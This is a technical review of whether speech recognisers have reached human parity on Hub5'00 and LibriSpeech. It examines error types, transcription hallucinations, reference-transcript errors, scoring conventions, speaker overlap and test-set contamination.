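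Microsoft's machine led by only 0.1 points on the Switchboard part. IBM's experiment used more careful people, and five of its six transcripts have a lower WER than the machine's 5.8%. On the CallHome part, all six, including the unchecked ones, beat the machine's 11.0% by more than two points. The 2016 claim holds when the machine is compared with ordinary commercial transcription of isolated segments, but on CallHome it fails when competent people hear the whole call.

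Even IBM's human baseline may be too high. In the 2021 paper that reported IBM's last Switchboard record, Tüske and colleagues acknowledged that the human error rate "might also have been overestimated".

Microsoft narrowed its own wording within a year. The abstract of its technical report, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, refers to measuring "the human error rate" and states that the system "has reached human parity". The abstract of the 2017 journal version, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, gives the same four scores and still states that the system "edges past the human benchmark". But it refers to "a human error rate" for "commercial bulk transcription" and omits the claim of having reached parity. Its last sentence states that recognisers are "approximating human parity", given enough training data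 of the same kind as the test.

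## Whether people and machines make the same mistakes

The last sentence of that abstract adds that recognisers are approaching human parity "in both quantitative and qualitative terms". By "qualitative", Xiong and colleagues meant that people and the machine make similar errors. Stolcke and Droppo provided the evidence by comparing the 2016 recogniser's transcripts of Hub5'00 with those of Microsoft's vendor. WER cannot show whether the errors are similar, because it only counts them. Two transcripts with 59 errors per thousand words can differ a lot in how badly they mislead a reader.

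### Hard speakers and short words

Speakers who were hard for the machine to transcribe were mostly hard for the human transcribers too. Machine and human WER had a correlation of 0.65 across the 40 sides of conversation in the Switchboard part and 0.73 across the 40 in the CallHome part. Two CallHome speakers had extreme machine error rates of 37.5% and 64.7%. Both had joined a call in which someone else on the same line did most of the talking, and the recogniser treated each line as a single voice. Without these two speakers, the CallHome correlation rises to 0.80.

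The correlations are imprecise because there are so few speakers. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.65 runs from about 0.42 to 0.80. The correlations suggest that some recordings are hard for both people and machines, perhaps because of mumbling, a bad phone line or an unfamiliar subject. They don't show that people and the machine got the same words wrong.

Stolcke and Droppo also listed the ten most frequent errors of each type for the machine and for the transcribers. The same short words appear in most of both sets of lists. On the CallHome part, the machine wrote "is" for "was" 12 times and the transcribers did so 10 times. On the Switchboard part, each did so 9 times. "I" and "it" were among the three words that the machine and the transcribers each left out most often.

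This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Mansfield and colleagues point out that some counts in these lists are as low as 4, and that the words are among the most common in English. Zayats and colleagues found, in 1.3 million words of Switchboard, that the number of times human transcribers miss a word rises roughly with how often speakers use it. Almost any two transcribers would therefore have words like "I", "it" and "and" at the top of their lists.

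The machine and the transcribers differed in one kind of error. The machine transcribed a filled pause ("uh") as a backchannel ("uh-huh") 45 times on the CallHome part and 29 times on the Switchboard part, while the transcribers did so 5 and 4 times. The two sounds are similar but have opposite functions. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that people use intonation and context to tell them apart, whereas the machine had only its ordinary acoustic and language models. This confusion makes up only about 2% of the machine's errors.

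The opposite confusion, transcribing "uh-huh" as "uh", could not appear in the list because the researchers deleted all filled pauses from the machine's output before scoring. The scorer would have recorded this error as a missing backchannel. The machine missed at most 17 backchannels on the CallHome part, compared with 41 for the transcribers, so this can't have happened often.

### A guessing game without sound

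Stolcke and Droppo then tested whether people could tell the human and machine transcripts apart. Over four days at a 2017 speech-processing conference in New Orleans, they let visitors play a game. The screen showed the reference transcript of one utterance next to the human and machine transcripts, with the errors highlighted, and the player had to pick the human one. The game used only utterances in which the human and machine transcripts differed and at least one of them contained an error. Players could take as many turns as they liked, and most knew something about speech processing.

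The players picked correctly in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%. Guessing would do at least that well about 12% of the time, so the result does not differ significantly from chance. If the trials were independent, a test of this size would probably have detected a true success rate of 57% or more, but it could easily have missed one of 54%. The players also had some help from Stolcke and Droppo, who had told them about the filled pauses and backchannels, and from occasional misspellings that revealed which transcript was human.

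The software could play the recordings, but technical problems kept the sound off throughout. Players could therefore judge whether an error looked like something a person might write, but not whether a person would have misheard the recording. For example, "fifty" in place of "fifteen" looks like a natural slip, but hearing "fifteen" spoken clearly might suggest that the machine made the error.

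Players also saw one utterance at a time, after normalisation had removed many differences of style. A habit such as leaving words out instead of guessing shows up only over hundreds of utterances. The game is decent evidence that the machine's errors rarely looked absurd as text, which many people would not have expected a few years earlier. It provides little evidence about whether machine and human errors follow the same pattern overall.

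### Gaps and wrong words

Mansfield and colleagues looked for such patterns in the same two sets of transcripts. By their own scoring, people and the machine had similar WERs. They sorted the words into function words such as "the", content words such as nouns and most verbs, and conversational words, which include filled pauses, backchannels and cues such as "well".

The transcribers left words out more often, and the machine more often put in a wrong word. Both differences were highly significant on both parts of the test. The machine omitted 31% fewer words than the transcribers on the Switchboard part and 49% fewer on CallHome. But on CallHome it misrecognised 80% more content words and inserted about three times as many that nobody had said.

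The widest gap between people and the machine was in conversational words. People missed 8% of them on the Switchboard part and more than 13% on the CallHome part. The machine missed 65% fewer than people did, but misrecognised 81% more.

The 80% figure makes the machine look worse on content words than it was, because it leaves out the content words that people skipped. Mansfield and colleagues also counted runs of neighbouring errors by the reference words they affected. People had 427 runs that fell entirely on content words and 183 that mixed content and function words, while the machine had 482 and 101. People and the machine therefore made errors in about the same number of passages containing content words (610 and 583), but people more often left words out, while the machine more often wrote something else.

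Mansfield and colleagues suggest that people may have left out so many words because skipping unclear ones saves effort, whereas engineers tune a recogniser to balance insertions against deletions. Some of the human pattern is probably specific to this vendor's transcribers, since IBM's best transcriber left out far fewer short words on the same calls.

Machines also differ in how often they leave words out instead of guessing. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven current systems for a dictation start-up. On English messages read aloud in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe had a WER of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 7.3%. On whispered messages, their WERs were 34.7% and 8.8%, because Zoom's system left out 28% of the words and OpenAI's only 1%. One person recorded all the messages and whispered only 16 of them. But on whispered recordings of 107 other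 speakers, the four systems that had left out many words again left out 7–31%, while six others left out under 2%.

**How predictable the wrong words were.** Mansfield and colleagues also asked whether transcribers tend to replace what a speaker said with something more expected. They measured this with surprisal, which is high for a word that is hard to predict from the words before it:

$$H(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{preceding words})$$

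A word that a language model gives a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. For each run of errors, the researchers subtracted the average surprisal of the words in the transcript from the average for the words in the reference. A positive result means that the transcriber wrote something more predictable than what the speaker said.

In substitutions, both the machine and people tended to replace the right word with a more probable one. The machine's wrong words were typically about 30% more probable than the right ones (an average difference of 0.38 bits), and people's about 17% (0.23 bits). Mansfield and colleagues warn that their language model resembles the one inside the recogniser, so it would naturally assign high probabilities to the recogniser's choices. People may have relied on knowledge of the world that no such model contained.

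### Where human transcribers slip

Zayats and colleagues studied only human errors, but they covered far more of them than Hub5'00 can provide. They compared the older transcripts of 1,126 Switchboard calls with Mississippi State's corrections and counted the differences as errors in the older text, so the totals include some differences of style.

The older transcripts lacked 4.7% of the words in the careful ones. Of the words in the older transcripts, 3.2% did not appear in the careful ones, and over 80% of those were mishearings of a word that was actually spoken. Excluding substitutions, transcribers were four times as likely to miss a word as to invent one. This supports the finding that people tend to leave words out, since different transcribers produced these texts decades before Microsoft's test.

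When transcribers added words that weren't spoken, they often corrected the grammar. One speaker said "she had to be put in nursing home", and the transcriber added the missing "a". Mansfield and colleagues saw the same habit in Microsoft's vendor, whose extra words were mostly very common ones such as "a" and "the". The recogniser's extra words included rarer ones, usually next to a word it had got wrong.

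Errors were especially common around disfluencies, the places where speakers repeat or correct themselves. In "I want, I need a car", the speaker abandons "I want". Such abandoned or repeated stretches make up about 6% of the words and about a tenth of the words that transcribers dropped. Transcribers might, for example, turn "I I I" into "I I". They dropped words in these stretches roughly 1.4 to 2 times as often as the stretches' share of the words would predict, depending on the type of disfluency.

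Ten of the 22 most common conversational words also had far more errors than their frequency would predict, compared with only 2 function words and 4 content words in the whole vocabulary. Zayats and colleagues suspect that listeners use these words to follow a conversation without consciously noticing them, and therefore need training to transcribe them.

Some newer recognisers tidy up speech as well. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) tested WhisperX, a program built on OpenAI's Whisper, on recorded slips of the tongue. When a speaker muddled a sound, the program wrote the intended word in 81% of cases and the slip in 2%, and got the rest wrong. When the speaker used a wrong word, it wrote the intended one 43% of the time. Most readers would welcome these corrections, but they count as errors when the transcript is scored against a verbatim reference.

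### What an error costs

If some types of error matter more than others, two transcripts with the same WER may not be equally useful, and which is better may depend on who uses them. Someone reading the minutes of a meeting will hardly miss an "uh-huh" that a transcriber skipped, but it may matter a lot if a recogniser replaces a name with a likelier word. A program that holds a conversation needs the "uh-huh" as a sign that it can carry on. Mansfield and colleagues conclude that recognisers for spoken dialogue may need a lower WER than human transcribers have.

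In medicine, some transcription errors matter far more than others. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, give the example of "there is some extra bleeding" transcribed as "there isn't some extra bleeding". One wrong word in five gives a WER of 20% and reverses the meaning. They showed two eye doctors 298 mistranscribed patient utterances from follow-up calls and mock consultations, and asked whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. The sample deliberately included bad transcripts and had an average WER of 51%, but most of the errors made no difference to the doctors' understanding.

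WER did not predict well which errors mattered. Measures that compare meaning did better, but none was reliable. Before discussing the cases, the doctors agreed on only 79% of them, so no automatic score could have matched both doctors on every case. Most of their disagreements were over whether an error had a minor effect or none.

Several groups have tried to make the score reflect how serious each error is. *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to identify the errors that change the meaning, and counts only those. The paper gives the example of a 12-word sentence from a TED talk. One system dropped the "not" from "you have not changed the story", for a WER of 8.3%. Another kept it but added "uh" and "well" at the start, for a WER of 16.7%. Removing hesitations before scoring would only make the two scores equal, since "well" would still count as an error.

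Over about ten hours of Mandarin lessons and English talks, the system with the lower overall error rate (9.64% against 11.13%) had a slightly higher rate of errors that mattered (3.60% against 3.42%). The language model's ratings don't match human ratings closely enough for a gap of 0.18 points to mean much. It seems safer to conclude that the 1.5-point lead in overall error rate largely disappeared when harmless errors were excluded.

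Rankings on LibriSpeech can change in the same way. The metric in Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), *SITAR*, grades errors by how much they change what a speaker describes or wants done. A small version of Whisper had a higher WER than a large wav2vec 2.0 (3.97% against 2.90%) but a better score on this metric (0.105 against 0.134, where lower is better). The metric ultimately relies on language models' judgements. In a controlled test, it agreed with human rankings in 84% of comparisons.

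Both groups compared machines with other machines. Nobody seems to have weighted the human and machine errors on Hub5'00 by their consequences, so the 2016 parity claim applies only to the number of errors.

### Text that nobody spoke

Current recognisers also sometimes write fluent phrases or whole sentences that correspond to nothing in the recording. These errors played little part in the comparisons of 2017 and 2021. Researchers call them hallucinations, but Zayats and colleagues used that term for any extra or misheard word in a human transcript, such as the "a" before "nursing home".

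*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts. Roughly 38% of those cases included potentially harmful or misleading content. Long pauses made unsupported content more likely. In another experiment the paper cites, Whisper's large-v3 model produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

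Newer systems still have the problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings, and FunASR for 29.3%. A model trained to recognise when it should stay silent produced text for only 4.5%, so training can reduce the fault. WER is undefined for these recordings because the formula divides by the number of words in the reference, which is zero. Test sets made up entirely of speech can't reveal the fault either.

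Recognisers invent text during real speech too. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven leading recognisers from mid-2025 on company earnings calls and chose clips on which they disagreed most. Paid annotators listened to 3,611 clips and marked every transcribed phrase that matched nothing in the audio. Between 21% and 44% of the transcripts contained invented text or a senseless repetition, depending on the recogniser. These clips were unusually hard, so the rates don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

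Many inventions were harmless stock phrases such as "thank you" and "okay". But a language model rated more than a quarter of each recogniser's inventions as severe enough to change or contradict the meaning. Some occurred in transcripts with a WER of only 6.25%, or one error in 16 words. Measuring how natural the text sounded did little to detect them, because the invented phrases were often as fluent as the correct ones.

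A recogniser could mark a doubtful passage as unclear instead of guessing. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, asked 42 people to compare ordinary transcripts with versions in which a placeholder replaced the errors and a few correct words. From 980 judgements they estimated that a word hidden behind a placeholder is about half as bad for a reader as a wrong word. This applies only to gaps the reader can see, so it doesn't cover the words that Microsoft's vendor silently dropped. WER counts three errors whether a transcriber marks three words as inaudible or a recogniser replaces them with three plausible wrong ones.

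## What audits of the transcripts, scoring rules and training data found

Every WER on Hub5'00 depends on a reference transcript that people typed and on scoring rules that NIST chose. If the reference has a word wrong, a recogniser that gets it right is marked as making an error. Researchers have also asked whether recognisers had advantages that human transcribers lacked, such as training data that included the test speakers or test sentences.

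Faria and colleagues made the fullest check of the Switchboard part. A linguist corrected the reference transcripts, and the team then changed the scoring rules one at a time, rescoring the same machine transcripts after each change. The WER of IBM's record-setting 2021 system fell from 4.63% to 2.30%.

### Rescoring the Switchboard part step by step

IBM gave Faria and colleagues the output of its 2021 research system. In early 2022 they also archived output from four commercial services (Microsoft, Amazon, Google and an older model of IBM's Watson) and from a baseline built with the open-source toolkit Kaldi. The baseline ran on software from their own company, Mod9 Technologies.

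| Scoring | IBM research | Microsoft | Amazon | Google | Kaldi baseline | IBM Watson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | 4.63 | 8.62 | 8.25 | 11.10 | 10.18 | 12.37 |
| Newer list of equivalent spellings | 4.39 | 7.95 | 8.05 | 10.86 | 9.92 | 12.20 |
| Corrected reference | 2.72 | 6.08 | 5.65 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 10.42 |
| Contractions accepted in either form | 2.63 | 5.79 | 5.51 | 8.41 | 8.07 | 10.29 |
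| Hesitations removed from output | 2.45 | 5.30 | 5.28 | 8.41 | 7.86 | 9.99 |
| Backchannels optional | 2.43 | 4.54 | 5.17 | 7.55 | 7.77 | 9.77 |
| Backchannels removed from output | 2.37 | 4.54 | 5.08 | 7.55 | 6.48 | 9.72 |
| Reference treated as one long segment | 2.30 | 4.50 | 5.01 | 6.42 | 6.43 | 9.67 |

(WER in per cent. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.)

The list of equivalent spellings defines which forms the scorer treats as the same word. Later evaluations had added backchannels to it. With the newer list, IBM's system scored 4.39%, close to the 4.3% IBM had published.

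Correcting the reference made the largest difference for most of the systems. It lowered the WER of all six by 1.7 to 2.4 points, regardless of how accurate they were. We would expect this if the old reference disagreed with the audio on about 2% of the words, because those errors would raise every recogniser's WER by roughly the same amount. The linguist could consult four transcripts from commercial human services but no machine output, so the corrections are unlikely to favour machines.

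An error rate of 2% would not be unusual for careful transcription. ISIP's correctors of the original Switchboard collection averaged about that when they all worked on the same conversation, and most of their errors were in contractions and words spoken while laughing. *Many uses, many annotations for large speech corpora* compares the finished corrections with an earlier version of the whole collection. Sounds such as "uh-huh" accounted for about 30% of the substitutions between the two and 21% of the insertions and deletions. These were training recordings, but the same kinds of word also cause problems in Hub5'00.

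NIST's software splits every contraction in the reference and in the recogniser's output, so "i'm" becomes "i am". If a speaker says "i'm sure" and the recogniser outputs "him sure", the software counts two errors in three words, rather than one error in two.

| | Contraction kept | Contraction split |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | i'm sure | i am sure |
| Output | him sure | him sure |
| Errors | 1 substitution | 1 substitution, 1 deletion |
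| WER | 1/2 = 50% | 2/3 = 67% |

If the scorer splits "i'm" into "i am" and the recogniser mishears it as a single different word, that counts as two errors. A correct "i'm" also counts as two correct words, so splitting raises the WER only if the recogniser gets contractions wrong more often than other words. Contractions make up about 6% of the words in the Switchboard part. If a recogniser got 10% of them wrong and 4% of everything else, splitting would raise its WER from 4.4% to 4.7%. Splitting can also reduce the number of errors. If the reference were "i'm sure" and the output "i was sure", the split version would have one error and the unsplit version two.

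Faria and colleagues let the reference accept either form, which lowered the scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points. They had also asked the linguist to restore the contractions the speakers used, and these restorations made up the vast majority of the changes to the reference. The restorations probably don't explain most of the large drop in the WERs, because the scorer still split contractions in both texts at that step, which should have cancelled most of the effect. Most of the drop presumably came from a smaller number of words that the old reference had wrong, but Faria and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

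**Hesitations and backchannels.** Under NIST's rules, a recogniser may leave out an "uh" without penalty. Take a system with E errors on N words, whose developers have to decide whether it should write hesitations down. If e is the chance of getting one wrong, writing it down changes the expected WER from E/N to

$$\frac{E + e}{N + 1}$$

which is lower only if e is smaller than E/N. A system with a WER of 5% would have to get more than 95% of hesitations right for this to pay. Removing them from the output is therefore nearly always the better choice, and Microsoft's researchers had done so in 2016.

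The same rules required backchannels. Google's service never outputs them, so every "uh-huh" in the reference counted as an error. Making backchannels optional lowered the service's WER by 0.9 points. Faria and colleagues then deleted backchannels from the other systems' output, so that systems were not penalized for trying to transcribe them. The final scores therefore measure an easier task than verbatim transcription.

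The rule changes altered the ranking too. Amazon led Microsoft by 0.4 points under the original files but trailed it by 0.5 at the end. Google started 0.9 points behind the Kaldi baseline and finished level with it. IBM's research system was far ahead throughout, and its relative lead grew. It made 37% as many errors as Watson at first and 24% as many at the end.

The paper's title refers to another experiment. Faria and colleagues added 28 missing words to the Kaldi baseline's vocabulary and had it list up to 10,000 alternatives for each phrase. The scoring program then picked whichever alternative best matched the reference, which gave a WER of 0.18%. No usable system can reach that score, because it would have no reference to choose by. The right words were nearly always among the candidates, but with lists that long a program could also match many mistakes in a reference.

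Scores labelled "Switchboard" still vary widely. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) lists 11.54% for Mistral's Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 and 13.14% for Whisper, although both score below 2% on test-clean. Differences in which calls are used and how they are scored may explain part of this, since Microsoft's service could score either 8.62% or 4.50% on the same recordings. Koluguri, Meister and colleagues (2026) note in *Preference-ASR* that popular test sets still have different conventions for numbers, disfluencies, names and capital letters.

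### Human transcription services under the same rules

Faria and colleagues also bought transcripts of the Switchboard part from human transcription services and scored them against the corrected reference.

| Transcript | WER | Precision | Recall | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TranscribeMe, verbatim | 4.33 | 97.5 | 96.2 | $2.75 |
| Rev.com | 4.84 | 97.3 | 95.7 | $1.25 |
| cielo24, no speaker labels | 11.72 | 97.2 | 89.1 | $2.00 |
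| TranscribeMe, first draft, no speaker labels | 12.95 | 97.3 | 87.7 | $0.79 |
| IBM research | 2.30 | 98.1 | 98.1 | – |
| Microsoft | 4.50 | 96.4 | 96.0 | $0.033 |
| Amazon | 5.01 | 96.1 | 96.2 | $0.048 |
| Google | 6.42 | 95.3 | 94.3 | $0.072 |
| IBM Watson | 9.67 | 93.0 | 91.6 | $0.040 |

(WER, precision and recall in per cent.)

Microsoft's commercial service had a WER between those of the two human services that labelled the speakers, at less than a thirtieth of the price. The two human transcripts without speaker labels had much higher WERs, but those scores are less reliable because Faria and colleagues had to merge both speakers' words into one reference, which may have put overlapping words in the wrong order.

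Much of what WER counts against people is words left out. Precision ignores those. With C for the number of correct words,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{C}{C + I + S}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{C}{C + D + S}$$

If a speaker says "i i i moved to to dallas" and the transcriber writes "i moved to dallas", the transcript is missing three of the seven spoken words. Its WER is 43% and its recall is 57%, but its precision is 100% because every word in it is correct.

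The four human transcripts differ by a factor of three in WER but by only 0.3 points in precision. TranscribeMe charges more than three times as much for its verbatim version, which mostly adds words that the cheaper version leaves out. No commercial recogniser matched the human services on precision, but IBM's research system beat them all. A transcriber can raise precision by skipping anything doubtful, but IBM's system also had the highest recall, so skipping words does not explain its result.

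Faria and colleagues call IBM's 2.3% "super-human", and the system clearly did beat these services. It is less clear whether it beat the careful transcribers IBM hired in 2017. The best of them scored 5.1% under the older scoring, and Faria and colleagues did not rescore their transcripts. The new reference and rules lowered the machines' WERs by 2.3 to 4.7 points. A 2.3-point drop would put the best transcriber at about 2.8%, half a point behind IBM's system, and a somewhat larger drop would put the transcriber level or ahead.

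### Knowing where each utterance starts

NIST let research systems use the reference segmentation, which gives the start and end of every utterance. For the Switchboard part, that gives 1,834 short clips totalling 123 minutes. A customer of a commercial service has no such segmentation and uploads each side of a call whole, which comes to 200 minutes, much of it silence while the other person talks. The recogniser must then also detect which parts are speech, and it can miss a quiet "yeah" or transcribe a noise.

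Faria and colleagues ran five of the systems with and without the reference segmentation. With it, Google's WER fell from 6.42% to 5.09%, Amazon's from 5.01% to 4.29%, Microsoft's from 4.50% to 4.03% and the Kaldi baseline's from 6.43% to 5.94%. Watson's hardly changed. IBM's research system had used the segmentation from the start, so its 2.30% is not directly comparable with the commercial scores. If its WER rose by 1.3 points without the segmentation, as Google's did, it would be 3.6%, still below the 4.33% of the best human service. The transcribers at that service also had an advantage, because they received both sides of each call and could follow the conversation.

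How the reference transcript is segmented also affects the score. NIST's software matches words to utterances by time, so a word with a slightly wrong time stamp can be assigned to the neighbouring utterance and count as two errors. Merging the reference into one long segment removes this problem. Doing so lowered Google's WER by 1.1 points and the others' by 0.1 or less.

### Familiar speakers and tuned settings

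Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard part of the test set, 36 also appear in the training calls, some in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues called this the test set's biggest problem, because their acoustic models were "very good at memorizing speech patterns seen during training". Stolcke and Droppo suspect that NIST overlooked the overlap, and they checked whether it mattered.

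| | 36 speakers in the training calls | 4 new speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's machine | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 6.0 | 7.7 |

(Average WER per speaker, in per cent.)

The machine did worse on the four speakers who were not in its training data, but so did the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers. Stolcke and Droppo concluded that these four people were simply harder to understand.

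Four speakers are very few, however. If familiarity helped the machine, its gap between new and familiar speakers should exceed the human gap. The machine's gap is 1.6 points and the human one 1.7, for a difference of −0.1. The spread and correlation that Stolcke and Droppo report imply that the difference between human and machine WER varies across speakers with a standard deviation of about 2.65 points. The standard error of the comparison is then

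$$2.65 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{36}} \approx 1.4$$

points. An advantage of two points from familiar voices would lie about 1.5 standard errors from the observed difference, so these data fit it less well than no advantage but don't rule it out. Microsoft's lead over its human transcribers in 2016 was 0.1 points.

Tüske and colleagues gave IBM's record system a further advantage by tuning its decoding settings on Hub5'00 itself. They listed this tuning, the familiar speakers and a possibly overestimated human error rate as reasons why their 4.3% is below the human 5.1%. To check the result, they ran the system on telephone calls from other evaluations, and for most of these they cite human error rates from IBM's 2017 experiment.

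| Test set | IBM's 2021 system | IBM's human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hub5'00, Switchboard part | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Hub5'00, CallHome part | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 2002 evaluation | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 2003 evaluation | 7.2 (Switchboard), 5.9 (Fisher) | 4.5 |
| 2004 evaluation | 5.2 | 4.7 |

(WER in per cent, under the older scoring rules.)

The comparison across test sets is better evidence than the four speakers. The machine matched or beat people only on the two parts of the test set on which IBM had tuned it. It trailed them by 0.3 points on the 2002 calls, at least 1.4 on the 2003 calls and 0.5 on the 2004 calls. People made fewer errors on the 2003 and 2004 sets than on the Switchboard part of Hub5'00, so the later calls were not harder in general.

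The tuning may account for little of this. The system's word error rate was 4.6% on the calls labelled Switchboard in the 2001 evaluation, which were not used for tuning. It was 5.5% and 9.0% on calls from two later Switchboard collections in the same evaluation, so a poor match with the training calls seems to have mattered more than the tuning.

The gains over the years did not depend on one test set. To check this, Saon and colleagues reported results on calls from 2002 to 2004, which hardly anyone had used for a decade. The extra sound input lowered one network's WER from 7.7% to 7.2% on the Switchboard part and from 11.7% to 10.7% on the 2002 calls.

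### Errors and old spellings in LibriSpeech's references

LibriSpeech's reference transcripts come from printed books, so they are wrong wherever a reader skipped or changed a word and the automatic alignment didn't catch it. Faria and colleagues published a hand-checked count of reference errors for Switchboard, but nobody seems to have done the same for test-clean or test-other.

Research on speech synthesis provides some indirect evidence. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran three recognisers on the human recordings of 500 sentences from the LibriSpeech development and test sets. The share of words that none of the three recovered was 0.5% among common words and 21.6% among very rare words, which occur less than about once in three million words of English.

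Over all four frequency bands, this comes to about 170 of 10,400 words, or 1.7%. This is not an error rate for the references, because the recognisers may all make the same mistake or the recording may be unclear. Two hundred of the sentences were chosen because they had the most rare words, which raises the figure. Some of the misses are differences of spelling. The recognisers change a dialect word such as "hisself" to "himself", and a listener cannot tell whether a character's name is spelled "Bessy" or "Bessie".

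Scoring penalises an accurate transcriber when the reference uses a spelling that can't be guessed from the audio, even though that spelling isn't exactly wrong. For example, older books often print "any one" where a modern writer would put "anyone". If a transcriber writes "anyone", the scorer counts one substitution and one deletion, unless the normalisation covers that pair.

### Recognisers that learn the answer key

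A recogniser can avoid these penalties by learning the conventions of the reference transcripts. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, summarises tests of this on 11 open recognisers. Hume AI, the company behind the research, also runs speech tests with private recordings, so it has an interest in the result.

Their clearest case is VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches. Lebryk and colleagues flagged a reference word as wrong if four recognisers unanimously disagreed with it, and found such errors in about 3% of the words. Human annotators had marked 93% of the same errors. In one recording, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference omits "Thank you", and so did six of the 11 recognisers. When a generic synthetic voice spoke the same sentence, all 11 included it. The six could evidently recognise the words, but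 something in the sound of the original recording led them to produce the reference text. Across the test set, the recognisers that behaved this way reproduced 18–30% of the wrong passages, and those with the lowest WERs reproduced the most.

Researchers silenced spoken numbers in LibriSpeech recordings, and some of the highest-scoring recognisers still wrote the missing number in roughly 30–40% of cases. Several of these recognisers did so less often on new recordings by 14 LibriVox readers who had started after the recognisers' training ended. Context can make a number guessable, but that alone would not explain why the recognisers wrote the missing number more often on the LibriSpeech recordings.

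The spelling of "any one" gave a similar result. Six recognisers output "any one" in a test sentence where the reference has "any one", but only two did so in a sentence where the reference has "anyone". At least four therefore changed their spelling between the sentences, although the two forms sound alike.

Such findings are one reason for private test sets. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced 11 of them, with about 30 hours of speech from two commercial suppliers. Hugging Face publishes only averages over several sets, so that developers can't tune to a single one. But the suppliers also sell training data, so a developer who buys similar recordings from them could still gain an advantage.

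### Test books in the training text of language models

Large language models bring another risk, because their training data may include the books from which the LibriSpeech test sentences come. LibriSpeech's own collection of book text excludes the test books, but general web collections don't. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, searched the Pile, a public collection used to train many language models, for the 210 books behind the development and test sets. The books they found contain 6,873 of the 11,126 utterances, or 62%.

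It is hard to tell from a finished model whether this matters. Models trained on the Pile gave slightly higher probabilities to the sentences from these books than to the rest, but so did a simple n-gram model that was not trained on any of them, because the sentences were easier to predict.

Tseng and colleagues therefore trained their own models in pairs, using the same amount of text for both models, up to 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model's text included the 82 LibriSpeech test and development books that the Pile lacks. In one pair, including these books lowered perplexity on their sentences from 126.3 to 123.8. The effect was largest for the biggest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, and adding more text of other kinds did not weaken it. When the added books were instead 82 from LibriSpeech's training set, perplexity on the test sentences fell by only 0.6,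 so the models had learned something about the particular sentences and not just about old novels.

The researchers then joined the largest language models to a speech encoder. They kept both fixed and trained only a small connecting network on LibriSpeech's 960 hours, five times with different random starting points.

| Set | Sentences from the added books | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| test-clean | 3.94 → 3.50 | 3.96 → 3.61 |
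| test-other | 6.85 → 6.97 | 6.88 → 6.89 |
| Development set, clean | 3.59 → 3.77 | 3.28 → 2.77 |
| Development set, other | 6.51 → 5.93 | 7.39 → 7.01 |

(Average WER in per cent, without → with the added books in the language model's training text.)

The WER fell by an average of 0.18 points for sentences that the language model had been trained on and 0.31 for sentences that it had not. Training on the test sentences therefore can't explain the improvement, and most of the changes are probably training noise. The recognisers assigned higher probabilities to the sentences seen in training, but the difference was too small to change the words they output. This makes sense because the audio leaves little uncertainty about the words. The models' perplexity was below 2 with audio, compared with over 100 without it.

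The experiment is only partly reassuring. Its recognisers made about three times as many errors as the best current ones, so an effect of 0.1 points, which can decide the order of the leading systems on test-clean, would have gone undetected. Commercial models are also larger and may have been trained on each book several times, and both factors increased memorisation in these tests. Tseng and colleagues studied only leaked text. A developer who trained on the test recordings together with their transcripts could benefit much more.

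### Comparing scores of 1 or 2%

Small errors in a reference did little harm when recognisers had WERs of 10%. To see what they do now, suppose that a recogniser gets a share *a* of the words wrong, that the reference is wrong on a share *r*, and that the recogniser reproduces a share ρ of the reference's errors. If these errors are rare and fall on different words, the measured WER is

$$m \approx a + (1 - \rho)\, r$$

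Take a test set whose reference is wrong on 1% of the words, and three invented systems.

| System | Words really wrong | Reference errors reproduced | Measured WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | none | 1.5 |
| B | 1.0 | none | 2.0 |
| C | 0.7 | 30 | 1.4 |

(All values in per cent.)

System B makes twice as many real errors as A, but its score is only a third higher, although the two are still in the right order. System C makes 40% more real errors than A but ranks first because it copies some of the reference's mistakes. The 30% in the example is at the upper end of the range that Lebryk and colleagues found on VoxPopuli.

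*Voxtral Realtime* reports word error rates on test-clean of 1.60% for Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 and 1.84% for Whisper, a gap of about 120 words. If 1% of the words in the reference transcripts were wrong, two equally good recognisers would differ by this much when the share of those errors they reproduced differed by 24 percentage points.

The true value of *r* for test-clean is unknown, but the lowest reported error rates set an upper limit on it. Since *a* cannot be negative, the formula gives *r* ≤ *m*/(1 − ρ). Codesota lists 1.11% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, so the reference is wrong on at most about 1.1% of the words, unless that system copies the reference's errors. FireRedAudio's 0.67% lowers the limit further, again unless the system has learned to reproduce such errors. Its much weaker result on test-other would be consistent with that.

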